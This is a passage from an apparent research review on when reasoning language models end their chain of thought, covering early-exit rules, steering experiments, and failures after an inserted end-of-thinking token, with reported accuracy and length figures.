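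In three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this cut the number of tokens by more than half and kept average accuracy within one percentage point of full reasoning. However, full reasoning was only 1 to 5 points better than none on these tasks, so there was little accuracy to lose. The largest gain was on science questions, where one model's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 38.4%. But responses were limited to 8,192 tokens, and full reasoning on these questions averaged 5,444, so some of the full chains were probably cut off before reaching an answer.

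Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, use a simpler rule. At the end of each sentence, they compare the end-of-thinking token with the likeliest other token and stop the model when

$$\log\frac{P(\text{best other token})}{P(\text{end-of-thinking token})} \leq \tau$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the setting used for most of the models, the token has to be at least about 90% as probable as the most probable alternative. On mathematics and science questions, this rule shortened the reasoning of six models by 8% to 30%. Average accuracy hardly changed in four of them and fell by 1.7 and 4.0 points in the other two. The token's probability therefore carries some information about whether the reasoning so far is sufficient to settle the answer.

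Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, go further and argue that models know when to stop, but that ordinary sampling, which picks one token at a time, hides it. They kept several candidate chains and repeatedly extended those with the highest average log-probability over the whole chain. On these chains, the end-of-thinking token ranked first as soon as it appeared among the options. It ranked lower when they chose chains by the probability of the latest token alone. On 100 mathematics problems, a small distilled model scored 84% with ordinary sampling and 92% with the whole-chain search, which used 29% fewer thinking tokens.

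The search changes the entire chain of thought, not just where it ends, so the higher accuracy may come from better reasoning that naturally ends early. The experiment therefore shows that a model can readily stop after some chains that ordinary sampling tends to miss, but not that the model knew, partway through an ordinary chain, that it could already have stopped.

Jayabahu and Adeleke tested whether an internal state controls stopping by steering it. As the steering direction, they used the difference between the model's activations before and after its answer became likely. A push in this direction made the model stop sooner, and a push the other way could keep it from stopping at all. Steering equally hard along another direction had almost no effect on length. In the layer where the effect was strongest, a modest push shortened the output by 31%, but accuracy fell from 72% to about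 56%. The model could therefore stop without having settled on a good answer, and it can also keep writing after it has settled on one.

### When the token fails to end the reasoning

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inserting an end-of-thinking token often doesn't stop a model from reasoning. They used two early-exit methods on four models and counted how often a model later wrote another end-of-thinking token in what should have been its answer. With one method, this happened in 33.9% of responses from QwQ-32B, 16.3% from a 14-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and 1.3% from Qwen3-14B. The last two models are about the same size, so size alone can't explain the difference.

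When the models ended their reasoning themselves, they never wrote a second end-of-reasoning token. When the first token was inserted, they sometimes did, and the text before the second one usually looked like more reasoning, with "Wait" and further corrections. This text tended to be longer when the early exit had cut more. The distilled model rarely wrote a second token when the exit removed less than a fifth of the reasoning, but it did so about 40% of the time when the exit removed more than nine-tenths.

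Koh and colleagues suspected that later tokens paid too little attention to the inserted one. They tested this by adding a constant $\alpha$ to its attention score whenever the model computed a token of the answer:

$$\tilde{s}_{i,I} = s_{i,I} + \alpha$$

$I$ is the position of the inserted token and $i$ is any later position. Because attention uses a softmax, adding 4 multiplies the token's weight relative to the others by about 55, so a token that had 1% of the attention would get about 36%. The table gives results for the distilled model, including some simpler changes for comparison.

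| Change | Writes another end token | Accuracy | Length of answer in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 73.3% | 1,252 |
| More attention to the inserted token | 3.8% | 75.1% | 667 |
| A second end token inserted at once | 4.4% | 73.3% | 761 |
| A closing phrase before the inserted token | 0.1% | 74.6% | 444 |
| Further end tokens forbidden | 0% | 69.4% | 2,189 |

Extra attention to a token ten places earlier did not clearly reduce the failures, so the effect depended on which token received it. This is good evidence that the end-of-thinking token helps to cause the switch to answering, and that how much attention it gets affects whether the switch succeeds. Attention does not fully explain the failures, however, since the same intervention in QwQ-32B reduced them only from 33.9% to 28.0%.

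Forbidding further end tokens removed the sign of the problem but made the answers longer and less accurate. The model apparently kept reasoning but could no longer mark where the reasoning ended, just as models kept checking their work when researchers banned "Wait".

The extra reasoning was sometimes useful. Among 99 mathematics problems on which the distilled model had resumed its reasoning, increasing attention to the inserted token lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%. Presumably the early exit had removed steps the model still needed, and the model had been making up for them in its answer. The experiment by Phan and colleagues also suggests that models can keep working on a problem after the thinking block. In 55% to 78% of the word problems with a planted mistake, the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 ended their thinking with a wrong result but then gave the right answer. In one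 case, the model reached $20 in its thinking and then answered $18.

A model may also reason in its answer when there is no thinking block. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) switched off the thinking mode of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and still found explicit reasoning in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. In five models, strict instructions to give only the answer raised the share of answer-only responses from near zero to about 40%, while accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. Even a bare answer doesn't prove that the model has stopped reasoning, because it can still do some of the reasoning in its activations.

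So a single token can end a model's visible reasoning, but only with suitable training and preceding text. Training presumably helps to explain why inserting the token in the same way failed so much more often in QwQ-32B than in Qwen3-14B. When the model writes the token itself, the text before it has usually reached a conclusion, which would explain why a closing phrase worked so well. If the token comes after "so the train arrives at 15:05, and the answer is no", the model has little left to do but repeat the answer. If it comes after "14:10 plus 50 minutes is 15:00", the model still has five minutes to add, and it may add them in its answer.
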